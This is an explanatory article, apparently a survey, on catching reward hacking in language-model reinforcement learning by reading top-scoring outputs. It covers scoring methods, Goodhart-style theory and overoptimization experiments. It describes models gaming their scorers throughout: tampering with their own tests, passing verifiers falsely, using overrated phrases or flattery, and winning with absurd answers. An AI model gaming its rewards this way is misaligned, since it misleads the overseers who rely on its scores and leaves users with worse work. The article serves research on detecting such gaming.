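# Reviewing the highest-reward outputs to catch reward hacking during training

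## How outputs are scored in training and why experts can read only a few

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program produces an output, a scorer gives it a number, and an algorithm adjusts the program to produce outputs like the high-scoring ones more often. Developers of large language models use it after the initial training on text, to make the models better at solving problems, writing code or holding a useful conversation. The scorer is usually automatic, because a training run produces far more text than people can grade. Automatic scorers make mistakes, and the algorithm reinforces an overrated answer just as it would a good one.

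One simple response to this problem is top-score review, in which experts read the highest-scoring outputs. The reasoning is that training makes such outputs more common, so mistakes in scoring them do the most damage.

### The training loop

In each training step, the model writes several responses to every prompt in a batch, with some randomness so that the responses differ. Each complete response is called a rollout. In tasks where the model uses tools or talks with a user over several turns, the rollout is the whole sequence of actions. The scorer then assigns each rollout a proxy reward, a number that stands in for the true quality the designers want. Usually only careful expert judgement or a stronger check can measure true quality.

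Next the algorithm compares each rollout with the others that the model wrote for the same prompt. In group-relative policy optimization, a common training method, this comparison produces the advantage: the rollout's reward minus the average reward of its group. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, write it for a group of $G$ responses as

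$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{G}\sum_{g=1}^{G} r_g$$

Suppose four responses to one prompt score 2, 3, 3 and 8. Their average is 4, so their advantages are −2, −1, −1 and +4. The update raises the probability of the response that scored 8 and lowers that of the other three. The next step starts from this slightly changed model. If all four responses had scored 8, every advantage would be zero and the prompt would contribute nothing to the update.

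The original formula also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, and DeepSeek-AI (2025) used that version to train the reasoning model described in *DeepSeek-R1*. Dividing doesn't change the order within a group, but it spreads out scores in groups where they are close together, so a narrow lead can count as much as a wide one.

Best-of-N is a cruder way to use a scorer and involves no training. Researchers generate N outputs for one prompt and keep the one with the highest score. The method is popular in experiments because increasing N selects more strongly for high scores without changing the model.

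### Where the score comes from

For open-ended tasks such as counselling or fiction, the scorer is often a reward model, a neural network that gives an output a numerical score. Its training data are comparisons. A person, or another AI system, sees two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. The network learns to reproduce those choices through a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

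$$P(y^+ \succ y^- \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y^+$ and $y^-$ are the preferred and rejected responses, and $r$ is the score. If two responses have equal scores, each is equally likely to be preferred. A response that scores one point higher than the other has a 73% chance of being preferred, and one that scores two points higher has an 88% chance. These probabilities depend only on the difference between the scores, which matters when ranking outputs.

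Such a model is only roughly accurate. Baldo and colleagues trained one for counselling on about 30,000 preference samples derived from clinical psychologists' annotations, and it agreed with the recorded preference on 78% of test pairs. That is accurate enough to improve a language model for a while, but it also leaves many wrong judgements for training to reinforce.

In mathematics and programming, developers can often instead use a verifier, a program or model that checks an output against an answer or a set of tests. DeepSeek-AI's verifier for mathematics required the final answer in a specified format and compared it with the known solution. For programming, it ran the code on predefined test cases. The company didn't use reward models for reasoning tasks because it had seen them lead to reward hacking in large runs. In a later stage that mixed in general conversation, it used the preference-based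 reward only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps for the same reason. Verifiers check very little of an output, so a program can pass every test without solving the problem as intended, which is called a false pass. Many verifiers also return only pass or fail, so all the outputs they accept get the same top score.

A rubric falls somewhere between the two. It is a written list of criteria that a language model judge uses to score each response. A rubric for medical answers might give points for naming the symptoms that call for a doctor. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, model the judge's score as the sum of the response's true quality, a bias term and random noise. The bias term covers whatever the judge overrates, such as length, flattery or self-praise. The same sum describes a reward model's score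 fairly well, and it explains the interest in the highest-scoring outputs. An output can score highly because of quality, bias or luck, and a reader can't tell which from the score alone.

### Reward hacking and overoptimization

Reward hacking means earning a high proxy reward without doing what the task was meant to elicit. For example, if a telephone help desk pays staff for each ticket they close, an employee might close tickets without solving the callers' problems. The particular trick, here closing tickets prematurely, is called an exploit. In a language model, the exploit may be a stock phrase that the reward model overrates, or code that tampers with its own tests. Despite the word "hacking", the model need not intend the exploit, because one that turns up by chance and scores well becomes more frequent with the next update.

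Overoptimization is the stage at which the proxy reward keeps rising while true quality stalls or falls. A school judged by exam results may set its pupils a few past papers, and the pupils learn from them. If the school then spends whole terms on past papers, marks keep rising while the pupils know less about the subject. In *Over Optimization*, a chapter of his textbook on learning from human feedback, Lambert stresses that true quality first improves and then declines. He contrasts this with overfitting, in which a model keeps getting better on its own training data.

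Baldo and colleagues trained a model to reply to counselling clients. They tested its checkpoints, which are copies saved at different points in training, on a separate benchmark of simulated conversations that a language model graded from 1 to 6. The benchmark score peaked at 3.69 and fell to 3.37 by the final step, while the reward model's score kept rising.

Some authors use one term for both exploits and falling benchmark scores. Baldo and colleagues, for instance, treat the falling benchmark as the signal of reward hacking. The distinction matters to anyone who reads outputs, because an exploit can appear in a few rollouts well before it lowers an average, and that is the best time to find it.

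### The reading budget

The counselling run, the baseline for testing a system that writes penalties during training, was fairly small. Each step used 32 prompts with 16 responses each, or 512 rollouts, so the 200 steps produced 102,400 rollouts. An expert who reads 100 of them sees about 0.1%.

Reading the hundred outputs would take a little over eight hours, assuming five minutes each. Reading the full set would take about 8,500 hours, or more than four years of full-time work, and this was not a large run. DeepSeek-AI used the same batch size of 32 questions, with 16 outputs per question, to train DeepSeek-R1-Zero, but continued for 10,400 steps. That gives about 5.3 million outputs, of which a hundred is 0.002%. Late in that run, a single output could also reach 65,536 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), which would take much longer than five minutes to read.

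The expert reads only a small share of the rollouts, so the choice of which hundred to read matters a great deal. An exploit that appears in one rollout in a thousand would occur about 100 times in the counselling run, but an expert who read 100 rollouts at random would have about a 90% chance of missing it entirely. *SimHack* (2026), a paper on predicting when reward hacking will take over a run, warns that reinforcement learning can find a hack that is rare at first and rapidly make it more common.

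### Top-score review as a procedure

The rule turns the scorer's own output into a guide for the reader. In practice a review goes as follows.

1. The reviewers collect the rollouts from one or more training steps, together with the proxy rewards that the run has already computed.
2. They rank the rollouts by score, either separately within each prompt or over the whole batch.
3. They read the top k, where k depends on the hours available.
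4. They classify what they find: good work that earned its score, an ordinary error that the scorer overlooked, or an exploit.
5. They act on it, for example by correcting the scorer, penalising the pattern, removing a faulty prompt or going back to an earlier checkpoint.

Ranking the outputs takes almost no effort. Reading and classifying them takes much more, and can be harder than it sounds. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) gives an automated judge a question that can serve as a working test for the fourth step: does the response manipulate the evaluation to look successful, instead of completing the task? The judge must go by what the response does and disregard any claims in its comments. This test works well for code that edits its own tests, but less well for prose. In one example from the end of the counselling run, a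 client mentions meeting their wife after her dental appointment and having ice cream together. The model's reply praises how the client framed the story, asks what the wife was like "on that first date", and then offers a choice of other topics. The reply is warm and grammatical, so a reader has to know counselling and read the client's message closely to see what is wrong with it.

Wang, Hao and colleagues point out that a response can look fluent in isolation, and that a shortcut may show only when someone compares early and late checkpoints. This is a reason to review outputs from throughout the run. Proxy rewards tend to rise during training, so the top 100 outputs of an entire run would come largely from its final steps, when an exploit may already be widespread.

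### Ranking within a prompt and ranking over the batch

The choice in the second step changes which outputs the experts see. Suppose the responses to prompt A score 9.1, 9.0, 8.9 and 8.8, and those to prompt B score 6.0, 2.1, 2.0 and 1.9. A reviewer with time for two outputs reads the 9.1 and the 9.0 if they rank the whole batch, but the 9.1 and the 6.0 if they take the best response to each prompt. Ranking the whole batch therefore misses the 6.0, which is arguably the most urgent of the three to read. Its advantage is 3.0, against 0.15 for the 9.1, so training reinforces it much more strongly.

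When a reward model produces the scores, the gap between A and B may mean nothing, because the comparisons used to train the model don't determine how high a prompt's scores are overall. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (Wang, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) explains that any constant added to all of one prompt's scores cancels in the Bradley-Terry difference. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) proves that this also holds for rankings of any length. The constant cancels in the advantage too and has no effect on best-of-N, but it moves every response to that prompt up or down a list that covers the whole batch.

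In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) measured how much ranking responses by raw score differs from ranking them by score relative to the prompt's average. They took 378 prompts with four human-rated responses each and selected the 30% of responses that a reward model scored highest. Then they subtracted an estimate of the prompt's average from each score and selected again. Across six reward models, the subtraction replaced between 23% and 50% of the 454 selected responses. The replacements had lower human ratings than the responses they displaced, so the score differences between prompts carried some information about quality. But the study selected for good responses, while a reviewer is looking for undeserved high scores, and it does not show which selection contains more of them.

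Ranking outputs by advantage or within each prompt matches what training reinforces more closely than ranking the whole batch by raw reward. Taking the best response to every prompt also guarantees variety. In the counselling run, the top response to each of the 32 prompts at three different steps would come to 96 outputs, nearly the whole budget of 100. A ranking over the batch can fill that budget with responses to a few prompts that happen to score high. Ranking over the batch may still be better when one broken prompt gives every response an absurdly high score, because subtracting the prompt's average would hide the problem.

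Random sampling and LLM monitoring are the main alternatives to spending review time on the top-scoring outputs. Random sampling gives an unbiased estimate of how common an exploit is, but most of the rollouts reviewers read will be unremarkable. An LLM monitor is a language model that reads outputs or reasoning and flags suspected reward hacking. It can cover a whole run, but off-the-shelf models in the benchmark *RH-Detect* (2026) scored from 0.817 to 0.962 on a measure of how well they separate hacked from honest outputs, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

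Whether experts should read the highest-scoring outputs first therefore depends on how much more reward hacking they find per hour that way than by the alternatives, and on which kinds never appear among those outputs.

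## What theory says about errors among the highest scores

Sorting outputs by score partly sorts them by luck. A student who gets the top score in an exam is probably able, but probably also had a good day, and would tend to do slightly worse on a second exam. The same is true of a language model's top-scoring outputs, even when the scorer has no particular weakness to exploit.

### Why the highest scores are the most overrated

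Write the proxy reward as $s = q + e$, where $q$ is true quality and $e$ is the scorer's error. Suppose that both follow a normal (Gaussian) distribution, the familiar bell curve, and that they are independent. Quality has mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma_q^2$, while the error has mean zero and variance $\sigma_e^2$. With normal variables, the expected error at a given score lies on a straight line, whose slope is the covariance of error and score divided by the variance of the score. Independence makes that covariance equal to $\sigma_e^2$, so

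$$\mathbb{E}[e \mid s] = \frac{\sigma_e^2}{\sigma_q^2+\sigma_e^2}\,(s-\mu), \qquad \mathbb{E}[q \mid s] = \mu + \frac{\sigma_q^2}{\sigma_q^2+\sigma_e^2}\,(s-\mu)$$

The expected error in a score is the score's distance from the mean multiplied by error's share of the total variance. The rest of that distance is the expected difference in real quality.

Suppose quality and error both have mean 0, with variances of 3 and 1. An output that scores 4 then has an expected quality of 3 and an expected error of 1. For an output that scores 8, both double, to 6 and 2. Quality and error also rise together in best-of-N sampling. The highest-scoring of 10 outputs scores 3.1 on average, of which 2.3 is quality and 0.8 is error. With 1,000 outputs, the average top score is 6.5, of which 4.9 is quality and 1.6 is error.

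In this case, an expert who read the top outputs would find the model's best work, scored slightly too high. The expert would have no exploit to report, because the error is spread over all outputs and follows no pattern. Reward hacking requires outputs that score highly but are poor, so we need to know when average quality stops rising with the score.

### Quality along the ranking

Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, answer this for best-of-N. They replace each score by its quantile $u$, the share of the model's responses to the same prompt that score lower, and write $Q(u)$ for the average true quality of the responses at that quantile. A response at quantile $u$ beats $N-1$ others with probability $u^{N-1}$, and any of the $N$ may be the winner, so the average true quality of the winner is

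$$V(N) = \int_0^1 Q(u)\,N u^{N-1}\,du$$

They note that this identity predates their paper, but they draw new consequences from it. The factor $Nu^{N-1}$ is a weight that shifts towards the top of the ranking as $N$ grows. The top 1% of responses carries 1% of the weight at $N=1$, 15% at $N=16$, 47% at $N=64$ and over 99% at $N=512$. The formula uses only ranks, so stretching or squeezing the scores without reordering them has no effect.

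One further draw changes average quality by

$$V(N+1)-V(N) = \int_0^1 u^N(1-u)\,dQ(u)$$

This is because a new response matters only if it scores higher than the current best, and quality then changes by the difference between them. Since $u^N(1-u)$ is never negative, more draws can lower quality only if $Q$ falls somewhere along the ranking. If $Q$ rises to a single peak and then falls, $V(N)$ does the same, and once extra draws stop helping they never help again. So whenever best-of-N overoptimizes, there is a stretch of the ranking where responses with higher scores are worse, and a reader could in principle find it.

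### Gaussian, Laplace and heavy-tailed error

Whether such a stretch exists depends on how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger. Gui and colleagues assume that true quality has an upper and a lower limit and that the error is independent of it. An extreme score can then come from a good output with a large error or from a bad output with an even larger one. The score is evidence of quality only to the extent that the larger error is rarer.

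Suppose half of all outputs are good (quality 1) and half are bad (quality 0). An output with score $s$ is either good with error $s-1$ or bad with error $s$, so the odds that it is good are $p(s-1)/p(s)$, where $p$ is the error density. The table gives the chance that an output is good for three error distributions with a scale of 1.

| Score | Gaussian error | Laplace error | Heavy-tailed error (Student's t, 3 degrees of freedom) |
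|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 82% | 73% | 75% |
| 4 | 97% | 73% | 71% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 73% | 60% |
| 20 | over 99.9% | 73% | 55% |

With Gaussian error, an error of 4 is 33 times rarer than an error of 3, and this ratio grows with each further point. Higher scores are therefore increasingly strong evidence of quality, and the quality of the top-ranked outputs approaches the best possible. The Laplace distribution has a sharper peak and longer tails, and each extra point makes an error 2.7 times rarer, however large the error already is. With Laplace error, quality therefore levels off, and after that, drawing more samples neither raises nor lowers it.

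If the error is heavy-tailed instead, an error of 20 is almost as likely as one of 19, so a score of 20 is almost no evidence of the output's quality. The chance that the output is good falls back towards 50%, the same as for a random pick. Gui and colleagues calculate that best-of-N does best in this example at $N=11$ and declines from there. The highest-scoring outputs would be ordinary ones, some good and some bad, with absurd scores. An expert would see at once that the scorer was malfunctioning, but might not find a trick that the outputs share.

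### When bad outputs have larger errors

All three cases assume the error is independent of quality, which fits random noise better than reward hacking. An exploit is a poor output with a large error in its favour, so where exploits exist, the error depends on quality.

The simplest way to model this is to keep the error Gaussian but let its spread vary with quality. Gui and colleagues prove that the quality level with the largest spread then takes over at extreme scores, however low that quality is. The logarithm of the normal density shows why:

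$$\log p(s \mid q) = -\frac{s^2}{2\sigma^2(q)} + \frac{s\,q}{\sigma^2(q)} - \frac{q^2}{2\sigma^2(q)} - \log\sigma(q) + \text{constant}$$

The first term grows with the square of the score and depends on quality only through the spread $\sigma(q)$. Quality itself first appears in the second term, which grows in proportion to the score, so at high enough scores the spread has a larger effect than quality itself.

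Suppose again that half the outputs are good and half are bad. Good outputs score 1 on average with a standard deviation of 1, and bad ones score 0 on average with a standard deviation of 2. Among outputs that score 1, 69% are good. The share falls to 45% at a score of 3, 14% at a score of 4 and 1.5% at a score of 5. Although good outputs score higher on average, almost all of the very highest scores go to bad ones. With a large enough $N$, best-of-N is therefore less likely to pick a good output than choosing at random.

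Scores can be fairly accurate on average and still be unreliable among the highest-scoring outputs. In one of Gui and colleagues' simulations with larger errors on worse outputs, the scores had a rank accuracy of 0.83, where 1 would be a perfect ordering, but quality still peaked at $N=32$ and fell steeply by $N=512$. This is the theoretical case that most favours reviewing the top scores, although with real reward models they rarely found rankings that became unreliable at the top, and only in code generation.

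### Defects too rare to move an average

Developers usually judge a scorer by averages, and a defect that affects very few outputs hardly moves them. Gui and colleagues put a bound on this. Take two scorers whose quality curves agree everywhere except in the top share $\delta$ of the ranking. For best-of-N, their results can differ by at most

$$(q_{\max}-q_{\min})\big(1-(1-\delta)^N\big) \;\le\; (q_{\max}-q_{\min})\,N\delta$$

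The defect barely changes average quality until $N$ is near $1/\delta$. If it is confined to the top 0.1% of outputs, it can shift average quality by at most 1.6% of the possible range at $N=16$, 9.5% at $N=100$, and 63% at $N=1{,}000$. So quality that rises up to the largest $N$ tested may still fall at larger $N$. Gui and colleagues give an example in which a tiny fraction of errors are heavy-tailed and the rest are Gaussian. The heavy-tailed errors eventually dominate the extreme scores, and making them rarer only delays the decline in quality.

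Sorting outputs by reward avoids this limit. In a pool of 10,000 outputs to comparable prompts, a defect in the top 0.1% fills the first ten places on the list. A reviewer would find it within the hour, while best-of-16 averages would barely show it. The pool has to be large enough, though, because a pool of 100 would most likely contain no outputs from the top 0.1%.

Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, gives a small example that one can check by hand. A model produces only five outputs, *a* to *e*. The first scorer overrates the two rarest of them:

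| Output | Probability | True quality | First scorer | Second scorer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | 0.500 | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| *b* | 0.300 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| *c* | 0.160 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| *d* | 0.035 | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| *e* | 0.005 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

A random output has an average quality of 0.31. With the first scorer, best-of-N raises the average to 0.68 at $N=8$, but at larger $N$ it selects *e* more often and the average falls towards 0.10. With the second scorer, which overrates the common output *a*, average quality falls from the start.

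Sorting outputs by score helps a reader under the first scorer but not the second. In 1,000 outputs, *d* and *e* occur about 40 times in total, and the first scorer puts them all at the top. Reading those 40 would expose the whole problem while best-of-8 was still more than doubling quality. Under the second scorer, the top of the list is all *a*, but *a* also makes up about half of any random sample, so sorting saves no time.

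### Heavy-tailed error under a drift penalty

To limit the damage from scoring errors during training, developers often penalise the model for drifting from its starting point. They measure the drift by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two models give every output the same probability and grows as they differ. If a number $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty, the ideal result of training is a model that gives an output $y$ the probability

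$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\,e^{s(y)/\beta}$$

where $\pi_0$ is the starting model. The exponential favours the highest scores, and a weaker penalty (a smaller $\beta$) favours them more.

In this formula, error that is independent of quality leaves average quality the same as it would be under a perfect scorer with the same $\beta$. The factor $e^{s/\beta}$ splits into $e^{q/\beta}$ and $e^{e/\beta}$, and the second part cancels because its average is the same at every level of quality. This argument fails if the average of $e^{e/\beta}$ is infinite, as it is with heavy-tailed error.

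*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) analyzes training on heavy-tailed scores, where the chance of exceeding $x$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of $x$. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The paper proves that for any average score and any limit on drift from the starting model, however small, some model reaches that score within that limit. If the heavy tail comes from error and true quality is light-tailed, that model is no better than the starting one.

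The proof takes a very high score $t$ and makes outputs above it more common, so that they occur with probability $c/t$. Each of them scores at least $t$, so together they add about $c$ or more to the average, however large $t$ is. If $c=5$ and the starting chance of exceeding $t$ is $1/t^3$, then at $t=1{,}000$ such outputs go from one in a billion to one in 200, and the KL divergence from the starting distribution is about 0.07. At $t=10{,}000$, they need to rise only to one in 2,000, and the KL divergence falls to about 0.01. If the starting chance shrank exponentially, as $e^{-t}$, the KL divergence would be about 5 in both cases.

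This would be the ideal situation for a reviewer. In the first of these models, about 50 of 10,000 outputs would have scores in the thousands, and all of them would be among the top 100. A random sample of 100 would include none of them about 61% of the time. In the second model, only five outputs would have such scores, again at the very top, and a random sample of 100 would include none of them 95% of the time.

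Kwa and colleagues also study a version without KL divergence, which keeps only the outputs that score above a threshold, as a reviewer does. As the threshold rises, the average quality of the outputs above it returns to the overall average if the error is independent of quality and has a sufficiently heavier tail. If instead large errors become rare fast enough, as Gaussian ones do, and quality has no upper limit, average quality above the threshold grows without bound. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, also found that the outcome depends on the tail of the error. They distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which further optimisation is useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm.

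### Whether reward models have heavy tails

The evidence so far suggests that extreme errors are uncommon in ordinary outputs. Kwa and colleagues had Llama 7B-chat, a small chat model, generate 16,000 short texts and scored them with the open reward model Starling 7B-alpha. The scores were roughly normally distributed. Scores for 30,000 sequences of random tokens were harder to interpret because one outlier could indicate a heavy tail. They also searched for token sequences with exceptionally high scores, but the best one was so improbable that producing it 1% of the time would add 13 units of KL divergence, while raising the average score by less than 0.03.

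However, training may move a model away from ordinary outputs. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) reports that open reward models often look light-tailed on familiar prompts, but that rare extreme rewards are still plausible when the distribution of outputs shifts (as training makes it do by design), when the reward model is badly calibrated, or when an occasional outlier appears.

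Light tails don't guarantee safety either. Gao and colleagues had earlier found overoptimization with small reward models, which the theorems seem to rule out if the error is light-tailed and independent of quality. Kwa and colleagues think the two are probably not independent, because pushing a model towards outputs with high error also brings out features that make them worse. They give an artificial example in which quality follows a standard normal distribution and the scorer errs only on middling outputs, those with a quality between −1 and 1. If the score threshold is high enough, nearly every output above it is middling, because hardly any output reaches it through quality alone. They state that average quality returns to 0. By Gui and colleagues' result for Gaussian error, it should settle at 1, the top of the middling range, but in either case the best outputs are no longer among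 the highest scores.

*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) also drops the assumption of independence, but its result for light-tailed error is more reassuring. Quality keeps rising with the score, although the correlation between the two fades. When the error is heavy-tailed, quality can collapse, and it does so sooner when the tail is less heavy. Still, Kwa and colleagues' example shows that a histogram of scores isn't enough to tell whether the highest-scoring outputs are good. Someone has to compare the scores with true quality, which in practice means reading outputs.

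### How much errors near the top matter to training

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, offer the most direct argument for concentrating on high scores. They express quality and score as ranks between 0 and 1, spread evenly over that range, and assume that the score is a fixed function $f$ of true quality. After training with a drift penalty of strength $\beta$, average quality is then

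$$\int_0^1 w(u)\,f^{-1}(u)\,du, \qquad w(u) = \frac{e^{u/\beta}}{\int_0^1 e^{v/\beta}\,dv}$$

Here $f^{-1}(u)$ is the true quality of the outputs that score $u$, and $w(u)$ is the weight they receive, which grows exponentially with the score. The KL divergence depends on $\beta$ but not on $f$, so we can use the formula to compare good and bad scorers at the same KL divergence.

At $\beta=1$, the top tenth of scores carries 15% of the total weight. At $\beta=0.1$, it carries 63%, while the entire bottom half carries less than 1%. An error near the top therefore does far more harm than the same error further down. Zhang and colleagues conclude that overoptimization arises mainly from inaccuracy at high rewards. They also calculate that a scorer that ranks the top 10% correctly soon comes close to the best achievable result, even if it misgrades everything else.

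How far this applies to real training depends on the assumptions. The most doubtful one is that the score is a fixed function of quality, so two outputs of equal quality always get the same score. Real scorers overrate particular features, such as length or flattery, so one poor answer may score far higher than another that is just as poor.

The formula also holds without this assumption. If equally good outputs can receive different scores, replacing $f^{-1}(u)$ with $Q(u)$, the average quality at score rank $u$, leaves the rest of the calculation unchanged. The result is then almost the same as the identity for best-of-N. Both average $Q(u)$ over the ranking and put most of the weight at the top, with weights $Nu^{N-1}$ for best-of-N and $w(u)$ for this formula. The central claim that errors near the top do the most harm therefore doesn't depend on the assumption.

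Zhang and colleagues' examples use a scorer with the "top c% wrong", which reverses the order of the best outputs and leaves the others alone. A top score can therefore go to a very good output, but never to a bad one. At $\beta=0.1$, a perfect scorer gives an average quality of 0.900, and reversing the whole top 10% lowers it only to 0.890. Swapping the worst 1% of outputs with the best 1%, which is closer to what an exploit does, lowers it to 0.806. That loss is about nine times as large, even though it involves a tenth as many top outputs. For a reviewer, spotting a bad output among the top scores matters much more than telling excellent outputs from very good ones. The reassurance about ranking the top 10% correctly also holds only if that group contains no exploits.

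*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) models a scorer with a spurious component that can vary among equally acceptable outputs, which the fixed function leaves out. Training then multiplies an output's probability by an extra factor that depends on how the spurious component varies at that level of acceptability. If the drift penalty is weak enough, this factor can outweigh true acceptability. An appendix gives a two-output case in which training lowers the true acceptance rate even though the reward appeared predictive before training.

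Spreading scores evenly between 0 and 1 is a milder simplification, but it probably understates the problem because it keeps the order of the outputs and discards the distances between them. An output far ahead of the rest gets hardly more weight than one that is narrowly first, whereas training on raw scores would count its full lead.

The formula also describes an ideal end point, calculated from the starting model's outputs. In practice, training can reinforce only what the model writes, so an exploit it never tries has no effect, however highly it would score. An exploit that is very rare at first may take many training steps to appear, so reading the top outputs once at the beginning isn't enough.

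### How many exploits reach the top hundred

The theorems show that errors among the highest scores are harmful, but not how many exploits someone reading those outputs will find. That number depends on how the exploits score, and a made-up example illustrates its range.

Suppose a training run has produced 50 exploits and 9,950 honest outputs. The honest scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The exploit scores are also normally distributed, with the same standard deviation but their own mean. An expert has time to review 100 outputs. If they choose at random, they find 0.5 exploits on average and have a 39% chance ($1-0.995^{100}$) of finding at least one. The table shows what they find if they review the 100 highest-scoring outputs instead.

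| Average score of exploits | Exploits in the top 100 |
|---|---|
| 3 | about 35 |
| 2 | about 17 |
| 1 | 4 or 5 |
| 0 | 0.5 |
| −1 | 0.02 |

If the exploits average 3, the cutoff for the top 100 is a score of about 2.5. Around 70% of the exploits exceed it, compared with fewer than 1% of the honest outputs. The expert finds about 70 times as many exploits as with a random sample, and about 17 of the 20 highest-scoring outputs are exploits. If the exploits average 1, the expert finds far fewer but still has a 99% chance of seeing at least one. If exploits score like honest outputs, sorting brings no benefit, and if they score lower, it is worse than random sampling. When they average −1, the top 100 contains an exploit only about one time in fifty.

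The value of top-score review therefore depends on how highly exploits score. The spread of their scores matters as well as the average, as it did when errors were larger on bad outputs. If the exploits average −1 but have a standard deviation of 3, six or seven of them reach the top 100. Top-score review can therefore easily find a trick that usually fails but occasionally earns a huge score.

The same numbers show that exploits are much more common in the top 100 than in the whole pool. When exploits average 3, they make up 35% of the outputs the expert reads but 0.5% of those the model wrote. To learn how common an exploit is, the expert needs to take a random sample or search the whole pool for the pattern found in the top outputs.

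Exploits with low scores matter somewhat less, because training makes them rarer. But an exploit that scores low for the batch can still be the highest-scoring response to a hard prompt, and training then reinforces it. A reviewer would miss it by reading the top 100 outputs of the whole batch, but would find it by ranking the outputs within each prompt.

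## Controlled experiments on reward models at high scores

How much a reviewer can find among the highest-scoring outputs depends on the errors real scorers make there. Measuring those errors requires knowing the true quality of many outputs, and collecting that many human judgements would cost too much for most experiments. Researchers have instead used a larger reward model as the judge, split one set of human preferences between two reward models, or chosen problems whose answers a program can check.

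### A gold reward model in place of people

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) took a reward model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network), called it the gold reward model, and treated its scores as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one with the higher gold score as preferred. They trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these pairs. They then optimised a language model against one proxy at a time, by best-of-N or by reinforcement learning, and scored its outputs with both the proxy and the gold model.

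The gold score first rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. Two short formulas describe the gain in gold score. Both use $d$, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The constant $\alpha$ reflects the gain from early optimisation, and $\beta$ reflects how quickly further optimisation reduces it. Both depend on the method and the proxy. For best-of-N, the KL divergence is $\log N - (N-1)/N$, and the gain peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$ and falls to zero at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, the gain peaks at $d=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$ and falls to zero at about 2.7 times that distance. The reinforcement learning formula fails very close to the starting model, where its slope is infinite.

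Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula after seeing results only up to $N=1{,}000$, and it still fitted when they extended the experiment to $N=60{,}000$.

Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$, so their gold scores peaked later and higher. With hypothetical values of $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.2$, for example, best-of-N peaks at about 1,400 samples with a gain of 1.25. Halving $\beta$ doubles the gain and moves the peak to about 200 billion samples, far too many to draw in practice. More preference data also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Using a language model with 6 billion parameters instead of 1.2 billion barely moved the peak.

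Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-N to reach the same gold score, so KL is a poor measure for comparing the two methods. The methods looked more alike at equal proxy scores. Reinforcement learning began with a wider gap between proxy and gold scores but eventually peaked at a higher gold score. Penalizing KL divergence had the same effect as stopping the run early and did not improve the gold score at a given KL divergence. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

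The falling best-of-N curve is the most useful result for a reviewer because it means that somewhere along the ranking, higher-scoring outputs were worse. Independent Gaussian error can't explain that. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to responses unlike those the proxy was trained on. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length even when longer answers are no longer better.

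The paper also includes the winning answers to one riddle, "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The best of 10 was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was a description of a tornado full of sharp debris, which scored 0.90 on the proxy and −0.34 on the gold model, and it still won at $N=1{,}000$. Anyone who read the top response would have noticed the problem immediately, although single prompts follow the overall trend only loosely.

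The same curve appears without a gold model. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) studied methods that train a language model directly on preferences, with no separate reward model, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*. They measured quality by how often GPT-4 preferred the model's output to a human-written answer. The reinforcement learning formula fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic curve. Correcting for length did not remove the overoptimization and may have made it worse, so length was not the only cause.

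### How far more preference data helps

*Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) repeated the gold-model design with a 70-billion-parameter judge and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. It varied the number of comparisons, $M$, from 600 to 300,000. For each proxy, it looked for the $N$, up to 8,192, that gave the highest gold score on 128 new prompts.

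The peak gain grew very slowly, roughly as $\sqrt{\log M}$. With the smallest proxy, this form explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak, compared with 99.0% for $\log M$ and 57% for linear growth in $M$. The trend also held when the researchers randomly flipped about a third of the preference labels.

The proposed explanation is an idealised model in which the gain from optimisation can't exceed a limit of order $\sqrt{\min\{\log M, K\}}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the KL divergence from the starting model. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the data limit, $\sqrt{\log M}$, by only about 40%. With 300,000 comparisons, optimising beyond a KL divergence of about 13 gains nothing more in this model and risks overoptimisation. Collecting more preferences before training therefore delays overoptimisation, but a long enough run will still reach it.

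### Preference models tested on human choices

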